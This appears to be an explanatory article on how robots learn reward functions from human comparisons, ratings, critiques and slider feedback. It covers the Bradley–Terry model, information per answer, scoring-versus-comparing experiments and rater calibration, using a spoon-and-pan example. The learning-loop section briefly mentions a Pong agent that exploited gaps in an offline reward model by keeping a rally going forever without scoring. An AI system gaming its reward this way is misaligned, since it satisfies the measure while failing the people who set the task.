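# Learning robot rewards from ratings and critiques of trajectories

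## How a robot learns a reward from people's judgments

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a robot learns what people want from their reactions to its behaviour. A person watches the robot attempt a task and judges the attempt, and an algorithm turns many such judgments into a numerical score for the robot to maximise. Usually the person compares two attempts and picks the better one. People can also rate a single attempt on a scale, mark its good and bad parts, or say in words what should change.

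Engineers use reward learning because a reward written by hand can easily go wrong. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot scrambling an egg. It is unclear how to express a good scrambled egg as a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a rough approximation often produces behaviour that scores well but isn't what anyone wanted. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) describes the usual way of writing rewards by hand as informal trial and error, in which practitioners keep adjusting the reward until the behaviour looks acceptable.

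### Trajectories, rewards and policies

A trajectory is the sequence of a robot's states and actions in one attempt at a task. For a robot arm, a state might include the joint angles and the positions of nearby objects, and an action might be a command to the motors. A segment is a short stretch of a trajectory, often one or two seconds of video. The policy is the rule the robot uses to choose its actions.

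A reward function gives each state and action a number for how desirable it is, and the return is the sum of those numbers along a trajectory or segment. Some authors discount rewards, so that a reward counts for less the later it comes. Christiano and colleagues do not, which amounts to assuming that the person does not care when something good or bad happens within a short clip.

Reinforcement learning is the standard way to turn a reward function into a policy. The robot tries actions, and the algorithm adjusts the policy to increase returns. Normally the reward function is given. In reward learning, only the person has it, so the robot uses a reward model, a learned estimate of the person's reward function, usually a neural network.

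Suppose a robot arm carries a spoon past a hot pan. The person watching cares about two features of the motion: clearance, meaning how far the spoon stays from the pan, and speed. Each runs from 0 to 1. The person's return for a trajectory is 3 × clearance + 1 × speed, though the person could not write that formula down and the robot has no access to it. Here are four trajectories:

| Trajectory | Clearance | Speed | Hidden return |
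|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3.0 |
| D | 0.9 | 0.9 | 3.6 |

A and B both pass too close to the pan. B has 0.2 less speed than A and 0.1 more clearance, which leaves it ahead by only 0.1. C is safe and slow, and D is safe and fast.

Robotics researchers commonly assume that the reward is a weighted sum like this one. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) uses one, with features scaled from 0 to 1, for an arm that carries a coffee mug. Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh note in *APReL*, a software library for learning from comparisons, that when people judge whole trajectories, the features can describe whole trajectories too, as clearance and speed do here. Neural reward models don't assume a weighted sum, but they are harder to inspect.

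### The learning loop

Most later work follows a loop that Christiano and colleagues scaled up to deep neural networks. The earlier systems closest to theirs assumed a reward linear in hand-coded features and controlled simple machines; theirs handled simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom and no hand-made features. The loop has four steps:

1. The robot acts under its current policy and records the trajectories.
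2. The system cuts segments out of those trajectories and shows them to a person in pairs, as short video clips. The person answers.
3. Supervised learning fits the reward model to all the answers so far.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to raise the return that the reward model predicts, and the robot acts again.

The steps run at the same time, so the robot keeps practising while the person answers. The reward model saves the person's time, since reinforcement learning can need thousands of hours of experience and nobody can watch all of it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) adds that if a system used human rewards directly, learning would stall whenever the person was slow to give one. With a reward model, Christiano and colleagues needed human answers on less than 1% of the robot's interactions.

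Christiano and colleagues showed contractors pairs of clips lasting one to two seconds each, and the contractors took three to five seconds to judge a pair. On eight simulated robotics tasks, training with 700 human answers performed nearly as well as reinforcement learning with the true reward, although it was less stable. The researchers also taught a one-legged simulated robot to do backflips, a behaviour for which no reward function was available, with 900 answers in under an hour. They gave these answers themselves, so the figure comes from people who knew exactly what behaviour they wanted.

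Repeating the loop matters because when the researchers collected all the answers at the beginning, the robot wandered into situations that the reward model had never covered. In the video game Pong, this sometimes produced a player that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so it kept the same rally going forever. Kharyal and colleagues call a fixed set of answers offline feedback and answers that arrive throughout training online feedback.

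Asking people to judge clips has advantages over asking them to judge whole trajectories or single frames. *PAWS* (2026), a method that trains the policy on segments, gives the usual reason against long trajectories, which is that people find them hard to judge reliably. Christiano and colleagues found that they would have needed many more comparisons to get the same results from single frames, and that with very short clips people spent most of their time working out what was going on.

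The system must also choose which pairs to show. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models on different samples of the answers and picked the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. This heuristic did worse on some tasks than picking pairs at random.

Some recent methods leave out the reward model. *SP3O* (2026) uses people's preferences to estimate the difference in return between two segments, and updates the policy from those estimates.

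### The Bradley–Terry model

Fitting a reward model to comparisons requires an assumption about how people choose. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, from a 1952 statistics paper. It makes the chance of preferring one segment the logistic function of the difference in returns. For segments $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ with returns $R(\sigma_1)$ and $R(\sigma_2)$:

$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \frac{e^{R(\sigma_1)}}{e^{R(\sigma_1)} + e^{R(\sigma_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(\sigma_1) - R(\sigma_2))}}$$

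Chess players will recognise the idea from Elo ratings, where the gap between two players' points gives the odds of a win.

In the spoon example, B beats A by 0.1, so the chance that the person prefers B is 1/(1 + e^−0.1) = 0.525. C beats A by 1.6, which gives 1/(1 + e^−1.6) = 0.832. The person chooses almost at random between A and B, and still picks A over C, the better trajectory, about one time in six.

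Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, multiply the returns by a rationality coefficient, β, which sets how reliably a person's answers follow their reward function. The figures above use β = 1. At β = 0, the person is equally likely to choose either option. At β = 5, the person prefers B to A with probability 0.622 and almost never ranks C and A in the wrong order.

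The reward model starts out with the wrong returns, and training has to correct them. It does so by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which is large when the model gave a low probability to the answer the person actually chose:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum \big[\mu_1 \log P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) + \mu_2 \log P(\sigma_2 \succ \sigma_1)\big]$$

The sum runs over all the pairs the person has judged. If the person chose $\sigma_1$, then $\mu_1$ is 1 and $\mu_2$ is 0. In Christiano and colleagues' version, the person can also call the segments equally good, which sets $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ to one half, or decline to compare them, in which case the system discards the pair.

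Suppose the person prefers C to A, but the current reward model has the weights backwards, with 1 for clearance and 3 for speed. It predicts a return of 2.6 for A and 1.8 for C, so it gives the person's answer a probability of only 0.310, and the loss is 1.17. With the correct weights, the loss would be 0.18. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, in this case by raising the weight for clearance and lowering the one for speed. Over many answers, the predicted returns come to explain most of the person's choices.

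In the Bradley–Terry formula, the chance of a wrong answer approaches zero as the gap in returns grows, but real people sometimes press the wrong button even when the answer is obvious. Christiano and colleagues corrected for this by assuming that one answer in ten is random. This lowers the probability that a person chooses C over A from 0.832 to 0.799 and caps the probability for any pair at 0.95.

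Under the Bradley–Terry model, a person who picks each of two trajectories about half the time must value them about equally. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, argues that the difference may just have been hard to notice, and that no amount of comparison data alone can, in general, separate the two cases. In votes from Chatbot Arena, where people choose between chatbots' answers, Xing found more circular preferences (such as X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X) than chance would explain. A model that gives each answer a single reward number cannot reproduce such a pattern. This evidence comes from text, not robots, but a viewer could also miss a small difference in a short robot clip, such as a spoon passing slightly nearer a pan.

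### What a comparison leaves out

Different papers make the same complaints about comparisons. A person has to watch two trajectories to give one binary answer. *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (Yang, Jun and colleagues, 2024) puts the information in that answer at no more than one bit.

The answer also doesn't show how strongly the person prefers one trajectory. "B over A" and "C over A" are recorded the same way, though the gap in returns is sixteen times larger in the second pair. Asking repeatedly recovers some of this information, since a person will waver more between A and B than between A and C, but it takes time. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) replaced the strict choice with a slider that let the person indicate the strength of their preference. In simulations and two user studies,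 the robot learned more effectively from the slider than from strict choices.

The answer also doesn't come with a reason. Hirota, Yang and colleagues (2025) make this their first complaint in *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback*. C stays farther from the pan than A does, but it is also slower. A person who picks C might be worried about the pan or might just dislike fast robots, and the robot needs more comparisons to find out which.

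Finally, the person cannot say that both options are bad. *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a frustrated user who wants to answer "A is better than B, but they're both bad!" Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between returns, so adding 10 to every return in the table would not change any of the probabilities. If all trajectories have the same length, adding a constant to every reward does not change which policy is best. But the comparisons don't show how far the robot still is from satisfying the person, and White and colleagues argue that this makes training more likely to get stuck on behaviour that is only better than similar behaviour.

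Researchers still use comparisons. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), which works with real robots, starts from Christiano and colleagues' method, though it calls binary preferences ambiguous and noisy in practice.

### Other ways to answer

A rating is an absolute judgment of one trajectory on a fixed scale, whereas a comparison judges two trajectories relative to each other. Each category on the scale is called a rating class. On a scale of bad, neutral and good, a person might rate A and B as bad and D as good, which a comparison cannot express. Researchers disagree about whether rating is harder than comparing. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons because they found that consistent comparisons were much easier for people to give than consistent scores, and Bıyık and colleagues also hold that rating takes more mental effort. White and colleagues' participants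 reported the opposite.

In a segment critique, a person judges parts of a trajectory instead of rating the whole. In Cui and Niekum's *Active Reward Learning from Critiques*, the person cuts the trajectory at chosen points and labels each piece good or bad. For example, they might label the piece where the arm lifts the spoon as good and the piece where it swings past the pan as bad. Two trajectories that go wrong in different places are hard to compare as wholes, and this method avoids the problem by asking about one trajectory at a time.

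In comparative language feedback, a person watches one trajectory and describes how a better one would differ. After watching trajectory A, the person might say "move farther from the pan". This remark identifies the feature the person cares about and how it should change, whereas a segment critique identifies where the fault occurs.

In all of these, the person watches and then answers, whereas in a demonstration the person performs the task, often by steering the robot with a joystick or a virtual-reality headset. Demonstrations provide a lot of information, but steering an arm with many joints is slow and difficult, and many people can recognise a good motion without being able to produce it themselves.

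A person can also correct the robot physically, by taking hold of it during the task and pushing it. Older controllers treated a push as a disturbance and returned to the planned path once the person let go. Losey and colleagues treat it as evidence that the robot's reward function is wrong, and update the estimate of that function while the arm is still moving. But pushes are imprecise. Someone pushing the arm away from the pan may accidentally tilt the spoon, and the robot can learn from the tilt too.

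Step-by-step praise or blame is the kind of feedback most similar to a rating. Knox and Stone (2009) introduced a framework for it, TAMER, in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*. A trainer watches the robot learn and signals approval or disapproval as it acts, for instance with a button. Each signal applies to the last few moments of behaviour. In *Deep TAMER*, a version with neural networks, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) match each signal to what happened between 0.2 and 4 seconds earlier. They call these signals critiques, but the trainer gives them while the robot is acting and does not mark parts of a finished trajectory.

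A TAMER robot learns to predict the trainer's approval and takes the action it predicts will earn the most immediate approval, without adding up future rewards. Knox and Stone justify this by arguing that an attentive trainer has already considered the long-term effects before pressing the button. With only 15 minutes of feedback, Warnell and colleagues trained a program to play the Atari game Bowling better than people do. But the method depends heavily on the trainer's foresight, and White and colleagues caution that always taking the action with the highest predicted approval may not yield the best policy when a robot has to control continuous motion.

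## How much a comparison, a rating or a critique tells the robot

A common argument for ratings and critiques counts the possible answers. Information theory measures information in bits, and one bit is what a person learns from the result of a fair coin toss. The argument has four steps:

1. A comparison has two possible answers, so it carries at most 1 bit.
2. A rating with $n$ classes has $n$ possible answers, so it carries at most $\log_2 n$ bits. That is 1.58 bits for three classes and 3.3 for ten.
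3. A segment critique that labels ten pieces of a trajectory as good or bad carries at most 10 bits, and a sentence can carry more still.
4. A robot therefore needs fewer ratings or critiques than comparisons to learn the same reward function.

Wilde and colleagues state the first step when arguing for a slider. In *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023) describe their key insight as the idea that scores can yield significantly more data than pairwise preferences. The first three steps are correct, but they only give an upper limit on how much information an answer can carry. The fourth doesn't follow from them, because an answer can carry far less than that limit, and much of the information it does carry may be unrelated to the reward.

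### Why answers fall below the ceiling

A rating with $n$ classes reaches $\log_2 n$ bits only if the person uses all the classes equally often. Otherwise the limit is the entropy of the answers, $H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$, where $p_i$ is the share of trajectories in class $i$. Early in training, most of what a robot does is bad, so it could guess most of the ratings. If a person rates 90% of trajectories bad, 8% neutral and 2% good, a three-class rating carries at most 0.54 bits, about a third of the 1.58 bits possible with equal use.

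This problem affects comparisons less. Two random trajectories from that robot are both bad 81% of the time, but the person may still see that one is less bad, and the answer can provide up to one bit. However, a comparison requires two viewings, and rating both trajectories would provide up to 1.08 bits, so the two methods give about the same amount of information per viewing.

Adding rating classes increases the maximum information a rating can carry, but it doesn't make people better at telling trajectories apart. For simple qualities such as the pitch of a tone, people can reliably distinguish only about seven levels, or a little under 3 bits, however fine the scale. White and colleagues found that having too few or too many rating classes can be a disadvantage.

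Much of the information in a sentence is about its wording. For example, a robot that could predict whether a person would say "move farther from the pan" or "don't go so near the pan" would have learned something about their English but nothing more about their reward function.

### Counting viewings

An advantage of ratings is that one viewing of a trajectory helps order several pairs. Suppose the person watches each of the four spoon trajectories once and rates A and B bad, C neutral and D good. These ratings order five of the six possible pairs (all but A and B) and also show that A and B are both bad. If the person instead used the four viewings for separate comparisons, they would compare only two pairs, and the robot wouldn't learn whether any of the trajectories was acceptable.

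The robot can learn a little more from comparisons by chaining them. If the person prefers C to A, C to B and D to C, the same five orders follow from three answers. But that takes six viewings if the person watches each pair afresh, and the robot would have to pick exactly those pairs before knowing the order.

The advantage of ratings over comparisons grows with the number of trajectories. Sorting twenty trajectories into classes of seven, seven and six gives the order of 133 of the 190 pairs, while ten comparisons give the order of only ten. This is how scores yield "more data". But the 133 orders all come from twenty ratings on a three-class scale, which together carry at most about 32 bits, so they shouldn't be treated as 133 separate answers. One careless rating can also put a trajectory on the wrong side of half a dozen others.

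### Information about the reward function

What the robot needs is information about the person's reward function. The usual measure is the expected drop in the robot's uncertainty about the weights $w$, which Wilde and colleagues use to choose questions:

$$I = H(w) - \mathbb{E}\big[H(w \mid \text{answer})\big] = H(\text{answer}) - H(\text{answer} \mid w)$$

The right-hand form is easier to interpret. It is the robot's current uncertainty about the answer, minus the uncertainty that would remain if it knew the weights. Counting bits gives an upper limit on the first term but ignores the second, which is noise.

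Suppose the robot has narrowed the weights for clearance and speed to two candidates, (3, 1) and (1, 3), and considers them equally likely. Finding out which is correct would take 1 bit of information. The robot can ask about two more trajectories, E and F. E has clearance 0.3 and speed 0.9, and F has 0.5 for both.

The robot can ask the person to compare C with E. Under (3, 1), C has a return of 3.0 and E has 1.8. Under (1, 3), the returns are swapped. A person with weights (3, 1) picks C with probability 0.77, by the Bradley–Terry formula with β = 1. If the person picks C, the robot's belief in (3, 1) rises from 0.50 to 0.77, and the question yields about 0.22 bits of information.

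The robot could instead show F and ask which feature most needs improving. This question yields about 0.11 bits, half as much as the comparison, even though the answer names the thing the robot is unsure about. The calculation assumes that each feature can reach 0.9, as in the earlier table, so either could rise by 0.4. Under (3, 1), better clearance is then worth 1.2 and better speed is worth 0.4. It also assumes that the person picks by a softmax over these possible gains, which here is the Bradley–Terry formula with gains in place of returns. The person then says "clearance" with probability 0.69.

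In the third row of this table, the person calls a trajectory good if its return is above 2.4, with the same kind of noise.

| Question | Belief in (3, 1) after the answer that favours it | Information |
|---|---|---|
| Is C better than E? | 0.77 | 0.22 bits |
| Which feature of F most needs improving? | 0.69 | 0.11 bits |
| Is C good? | 0.65 | 0.06 bits |
| Is D better than F? | 0.50 | 0 bits |

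The robot would learn nothing about the weights from comparing D with F, because D wins by 1.6 under both candidates. The person would find the question easy to answer. Comparisons therefore appear at both the top and the bottom of the table, and the choice of trajectories matters more here than the type of question.

The noise matters just as much. If people were twice as reliable when naming a feature (β = 2), the question about F would yield 0.35 bits, more than the comparison of C with E. How people choose their remarks is an empirical question, and Metz and colleagues warn that each type of feedback may have its own biases. *Improving interactive reinforcement learning* reports a similar result from its 2019 simulations of a learner taking advice from a trainer. More consistent advice improved the results a lot, while more advice made little difference.

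### The case for comparisons

One objection is that scores must be at least as good as comparisons, because sorting the scores recovers the comparisons. The data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, says that processing data can't add information to it. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested whether this reasoning applies to people.

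They ran seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. Each task had 100 workers, and chance decided whether a worker gave numbers or picked the larger of two. The researchers then turned the numbers into comparisons and counted the mistakes in both groups. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, a fuller version from 2015, revised some of the figures:

| Task | Errors, comparing | Errors, scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
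|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Age from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distance between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Spelling mistakes in a text | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Relevance of search results | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

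Comparing led to fewer errors in six of the seven tasks and took less time in all of them. The theorem still holds, but it doesn't apply here because people compare two things using a different, less noisy mental process than scoring each one and subtracting.

These results may not carry over to robots. The taglines and search results have no correct answer, so their "errors" are disagreements between workers. Those two tasks are the most like judging a robot, and comparing was four percentage points better in one and two points worse in the other. The gap for distances was much larger in the 2014 figures, 17% against 46%. The comparison group saw the same questions arranged in pairs, so its workers probably gave about half as many answers, which could explain much of the time saved. Two taglines are also quick to read, whereas two robot clips take twice as long to watch as one.

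Shah and colleagues also worked out how the errors shrink as answers accumulate. Suppose there are $d$ items and $n$ answers, spread evenly. In their model, a score is the item's true quality plus random noise with variance $\sigma_c^2$. Each item gets $n/d$ scores, and averaging them leaves an expected squared error per item of

$$\frac{d\,\sigma_c^2}{n}$$

In the Thurstone model of comparisons, a close relative of Bradley–Terry, the person picks the item that seems better after normally distributed noise with variance $\sigma_o^2$ is added to the difference in quality. With $d$ items and $n$ answers, the best achievable worst-case error is a constant times $d\,\sigma_o^2/n$. This shrinks at the same rate as the error from scores, even though each comparison gives only one bit. The choice between scoring and comparing therefore depends on how noisy each kind of answer is and how widely the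 items differ in quality relative to that noise, not on the number of items or answers.

The theorem leaves the actual threshold very uncertain. The constant lies between $0.0008\kappa$ and $5/\kappa^2$, where $\kappa$ is at most 1/4 and gets smaller as the spread of qualities grows relative to the noise. Even when $\kappa$ is 1/4, the upper limit is 80, so the theorem guarantees that comparing is better only if the noise in comparisons has a standard deviation about nine times smaller than the noise in scores. The fuller version leaves tightening these constants to future work.

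The researchers repeatedly drew five workers from each group and estimated the true quantities from their answers. For distances, where comparisons had been much less noisy than scores in the 2014 figures, the squared error was 0.168 from comparisons and 0.330 from scores. For spelling mistakes, where the noise was similar, scores did slightly better, with an error of 0.350 against 0.358. The researchers advise collecting a few answers of both kinds on items with known values, measuring the noise, and then choosing between them. A robot's reward function has no known values, so a designer would have to settle for checking whether people give the same answers when asked again.

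### What badly calibrated scores can still show

Raters differ in calibration, meaning how they translate quality into numbers, and these differences don't average out as easily as the random errors assumed by the scoring model above. A lenient rater might never go below 6 out of 10 and a strict one might never go above 4. Many researchers concluded that only the order of each person's scores is worth keeping. Correcting the scores can also do harm. John Langford, a programme chair of the machine learning conference ICML in 2012, reported, "We experimented with reviewer normalization and generally found it significantly harmful."

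Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, quote that remark and then prove that the numbers are worth keeping. Shah is the researcher who made the case for comparisons. Their central argument needs only two items and two raters.

Suppose a strict rater and a lenient rater each score one of two trajectories, A and C, assigned at random. Each person's ranking then contains a single item, so a method that uses only rankings has to guess which trajectory is better. Now say the strict rater would give A a 1 and C a 3, while the lenient rater would give A a 7 and C an 8. If the strict rater gets A, the scores are 1 for A and 8 for C, and the better trajectory, C, has the higher score. If the strict rater gets C, the scores are 3 for C and 7 for A, and the worse trajectory has the higher score. Always trusting the higher score is therefore right half the time, the same as guessing.

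But the gaps are different. The gap is 7 points when the higher score is right and 4 when it is wrong. This isn't a lucky choice of numbers. The gap in the first case exceeds the gap in the second by

$$(8 - 1) - (7 - 3) = (3 - 1) + (8 - 7) = 3$$

The middle expression adds up how much higher each rater would score C than A. It is positive for any two raters who both give better trajectories higher scores, whatever scales they use. A large gap is therefore slightly better evidence than a small one.

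Wang and Shah exploit this by trusting the higher score with a probability that increases with the gap $g$:

$$P(\text{trust the higher score}) = \frac{1 + w(g)}{2}, \qquad \text{for example } w(g) = \frac{g}{1+g}$$

With a gap of 7, the rule picks C with probability 0.94. With a gap of 4, it picks A with probability 0.90 and C with probability 0.10. Averaged over the two cases, it is right 51.9% of the time. The rule has to be random because Wang and Shah prove that no deterministic rule does better than a coin flip for every possible pair of raters.

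The trick comes from the two-envelope problem, in which a player sees one of two unknown numbers and must guess whether the hidden one is larger. The player can guess correctly more than half the time by drawing a random number and guessing that the hidden number is larger whenever the visible number is below the random one.

Even with many raters, if half score one item and half score the other, comparing average or median scores can't guarantee better than even odds of ranking the items correctly. For example, one rater with an extreme scale can determine which average is higher. Wang and Shah instead pair up raters from the two halves, apply their rule to each pair and take a majority vote.

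An advantage of two percentage points is small. In a simulation where both raters used the scale perfectly, the rule made about a quarter fewer errors than a coin flip, but trusting the higher score would have made none. With one biased rater, the rule made about 9% fewer errors than a coin flip. The result is best read as refuting the claim that uncalibrated scores contain no information beyond their order.

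Wang and Shah's theorem also assumes that each rater's scores agree with that rater's own ranking. They had conference reviewing and careful laboratory tests in mind, and they say the assumption may fail in crowd work where people spend very little time on each question. Someone scoring hundreds of three-second robot clips is much more like that crowd worker, so the theorem doesn't really conflict with the experiments of Shah and colleagues.

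### How steadily people use a scale

People use rating scales very differently. In *Robot Learning from Human Demonstrations* (2026), 21 people rated how human-like the same 52 robot-written letters looked, on a scale converted to 0–100. The average score a person gave ranged from 50 to 96, while the average score a letter received ranged only from 57 to 84. The scores therefore depended more on the rater than on the letter.

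*From "Thumbs Up" to "10 out of 10"* (Yu, Aronson and colleagues, 2023) reports the most direct test with a robot. Ninety crowd workers watched 200 three-second clips of a robot arm trying to press a button. Half rated each clip good or bad, and the other half scored it from 0 to 10. Nobody told the workers that the last 100 clips repeated the first 100.

The good-or-bad group repeated their own answer 76.3% of the time. The 0–10 group gave the same number 25.2% of the time, but came within one point 58.2% of the time and within two points 77.7% of the time. Random answers would match 50% of the time on the good-or-bad scale and come within two points about 40% of the time on the 0–10 scale. Neither group took noticeably longer.

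These figures show how far a real answer falls short of the most information it could carry, even on a task about as easy as robot tasks get. If each worker had a fixed opinion of each clip and every answer had the same independent chance of being a slip, agreement of 76.3% would imply slips in about 14% of answers. A yes-or-no answer with that slip rate would carry at most 0.42 bits.

The workers' standards also drifted within the half hour. Between the two halves, 74 of the 90 workers changed their average rating by more than a small margin, more often upwards than downwards. The overall pattern of answers shifted by a statistically significant amount for 27 of the 45 people using numbers and 15 of the 45 using good or bad. Differences between people were even larger. A típical person using numbers had a pattern significantly different from those of 84% of the others in that group, compared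 with 58% for a typical person using good or bad.

Yu and colleagues tried to correct for differences in how people use the rating scale with a method called STEADY. It sorts each person's numbers into a positive group and a negative group, putting each new number wherever it keeps the groups farther apart, so a 7 from a lenient rater can count as negative. Within each group, numbers farther from the other group get more weight. The researchers trained a separate TAMER robot on each worker's answers and scored it on the task, where results could range from −50 to 14. Robots trained on corrected numbers scored 4.2 points higher on average than those trained on good-or-bad answers, and 5.1 points higher than those trained on raw numbers. Raw numbers did slightly worse than good-or-bad answers, so the extra detail helped only after the correction.

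Evidence over longer periods comes from outside robotics. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers rate the same research idea twice on a scale from 0 to 10, typically about three weeks apart. Reliability was moderate, with an intraclass correlation of 0.59, where 1 would mean identical ratings. One person's rating had to change by about 4.4 points before the change could be distinguished from noise. The average rating rose by 0.44 points, which was not statistically significant. But the importance the researchers gave to criteria such as originality and clarity stayed stable. If people judge robots in the same way, their priorities may be steadier than their ratings, which would help a method that tries to recover the weights.

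The order in which people see robots may also affect their ratings. Participants in *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (2025) gave the first robot they saw an average overall rating of 3.86 and the second 3.35. This is weak evidence, because the sessions were rushed and the gripper broke partway through the study.

One remedy is to give people fixed reference points. In *How Much Progress Did I Make?*, Yu, Fang and colleagues (2024) asked one group to rate the quality of a robot's tea-making from 0 to 100, and another to rate its progress from 0 (not started) to 100 (finished). In one recording, the robot dropped the cup at the beginning and carried on. By the last step, the quality raters gave it 91 on average, apparently judging its latest movements, while the progress raters gave it 23. Progress raters also agreed with each other more, with an average standard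 deviation of 15.6 points, compared with 28.3 for quality raters. In a separate test on simpler tasks, rating progress took no longer and was no more work.

Progress scores don't measure how the robot does a task. When it dropped the cup onto the table instead of setting it down, but still finished the task, it scored 89 for progress, compared with 91.5 for a perfect run. Raters gave it 63 for quality, compared with 95 for the perfect run. A robot that brushed a spoon against a hot pan would get full marks for progress if the spoon still reached its destination.

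Liu and colleagues address drift in ratings by showing raters four trajectories they have already scored, two with similar predicted returns and two with similar paths. Raters can revise their old scores or skip a trajectory that is hard to score. In a small test with real users, about 300 scores were enough to train a simulated arm to press a button. A rating made this way is partly a comparison, and it saves less viewing time than an ordinary rating.

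### Saying how much better

The slider that Wilde and colleagues added to comparisons runs from −1 (strongly prefer Q) through 0 (no preference) to 1 (strongly prefer P). In their model, a person who makes no errors sets the slider at

$$\psi = \frac{R(P) - R(Q)}{\alpha\,\delta}$$

Here $\delta$ is the largest difference in return between any two trajectories, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how large a difference in return makes the person push the slider all the way. Values above 1 count as 1, and values below −1 count as −1.

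In the spoon example, the largest difference is 2.2, between D and A. With $\alpha = 1$, the person sets the slider at 0.05 towards B when comparing B with A, and at 0.73 towards C when comparing C with A.

A slider can give the robot much more information than a choice. If the person just picks C over A, the robot learns that clearance has more than 0.71 times the weight of speed. If the person sets the slider at 0.73, and the robot knows $\alpha$ and that both weights are positive, only one ratio of weights fits, 3 to 1. Geometrically, a choice rules out half of the possible weights, while a slider position short of either end leaves only a thin slice of them.

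Real people are much less precise than that. For their user studies, Wilde and colleagues assumed errors with a standard deviation of 0.35 on the slider, based on pilot trials, so a setting of 0.73 could easily have been 0.4. Their proof that the slider never has a larger worst-case error than a choice applies only to people who make no errors. Their simulations also added the same noise to slider settings and choices, an assumption that Shah and colleagues found to be wrong for scores.

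Under that assumption, in a simulated driving task, the learned weights matched the true ones more closely with the slider than with a three-way choice (first, second or about equal). On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the slider scored 0.86 and the choice 0.77 after 20 questions chosen for their expected information. With random questions, they scored 0.75 and 0.64, so the slider with random questions did about as well as the choice with selected ones.

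The user studies had 18 and 14 participants, who taught a robot how they wanted a drink served by answering ten slider questions and ten three-way choices. The weights learned from the slider were clearly better at predicting participants' later slider answers. But when participants rated the trajectory that scored highest under their learned weights, the ratings did not differ significantly between the two methods. Participants found the three-way choice slightly easier to use and no less expressive.

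## Ratings treated as classes with boundaries

The simplest way to learn from ratings is to treat each one as a noisy measurement of the trajectory's return. A person scores some trajectories, and the algorithm uses regression to fit a reward model whose predicted returns are as close as possible to the scores. This assumes that the steps on the rating scale are equal. A newer approach tries to avoid that assumption by treating ratings as ordered classes and estimating where each class begins and ends.

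### Regression on scores

Daniel, Viering and colleagues (2014), in *Active Reward Learning*, used regression to teach a robot to grasp. They accepted that people are better at relative judgments than absolute ones, but they wanted numerical scores because a big difference between two scores can express a strong preference. A robot arm with a five-fingered hand and no cameras had to pick up a cardboard box filled with metal bars. An expert scored grasps from −1000 to 1000, and the reward model learned to predict the score from the forces at the fingertips.

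The reward model was a Gaussian process, a regression method that estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. The robot asked for a score only when this uncertainty was large compared with the estimated noise in the expert's scores. In three trials of 150 grasps each, it learned to lift the box without tilting it, using 6, 12 and 27 scores. The third trial needed more scores because a thumb joint failed partway through and the robot had to find a different grasp. A simple hand-written reward based on the same forces produced grasps that lifted the box but didn't keep its orientation. In another trial, the robot used the reward model from the box to learn to grasp a wooden pestle, with no new scores.

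Just six scores were enough partly because the researchers had already decided that only the fingertip forces mattered, so the model had little left to learn. A journal version by Daniel, Viering and colleagues (2015) added a pendulum task on a real robot and a new rule for choosing which attempts to show the expert.

El Asri, Geist and colleagues (2016), in *Score-based Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what regression can guarantee. They assume that a score $v$ is the discounted return plus noise:

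$$v = \sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t) + \eta$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, $r(s_t)$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\eta$ is noise with mean zero. The reward is a weighted sum of $d$ features, and the algorithm picks the weights that minimise the squared differences between scores and predicted returns. With $n$ scored trajectories, the squared error in the learned reward shrinks roughly in proportion to $d/n$. The trajectories can come from any policy, good or bad, so an engineer can have an expert score old recordings. *Distance Minimization for Reward Learning from Scored Trajectories* (Burchfiel, 2016) also has the expert score trajectories instead of demonstrating the task. It proves that finding a policy to generate the most informative trajectories for scoring is strongly NP-hard, so a fast exact method is unlikely to exist.

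When a person gives a single score to a whole trajectory, the algorithm has to work out which moments earned it. *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning* (Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2019) introduced reward sketching, in which the person gives a running score of the robot's progress towards the goal. Cabi and colleagues trained a reward function on these sketches and used it to label all their old robot recordings, including those made for other tasks. They then trained policies on the labelled recordings without running the robot during learning. Some of these policies outperformed people operating the robot by remote control.

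### The equal-steps assumption

If a score is the return plus noise that averages to zero, then going from 1 to 2 must add as much return as going from 9 to 10. With verbal ratings, the researcher has to choose the numbers, usually 0 for bad, 1 for neutral and 2 for good.

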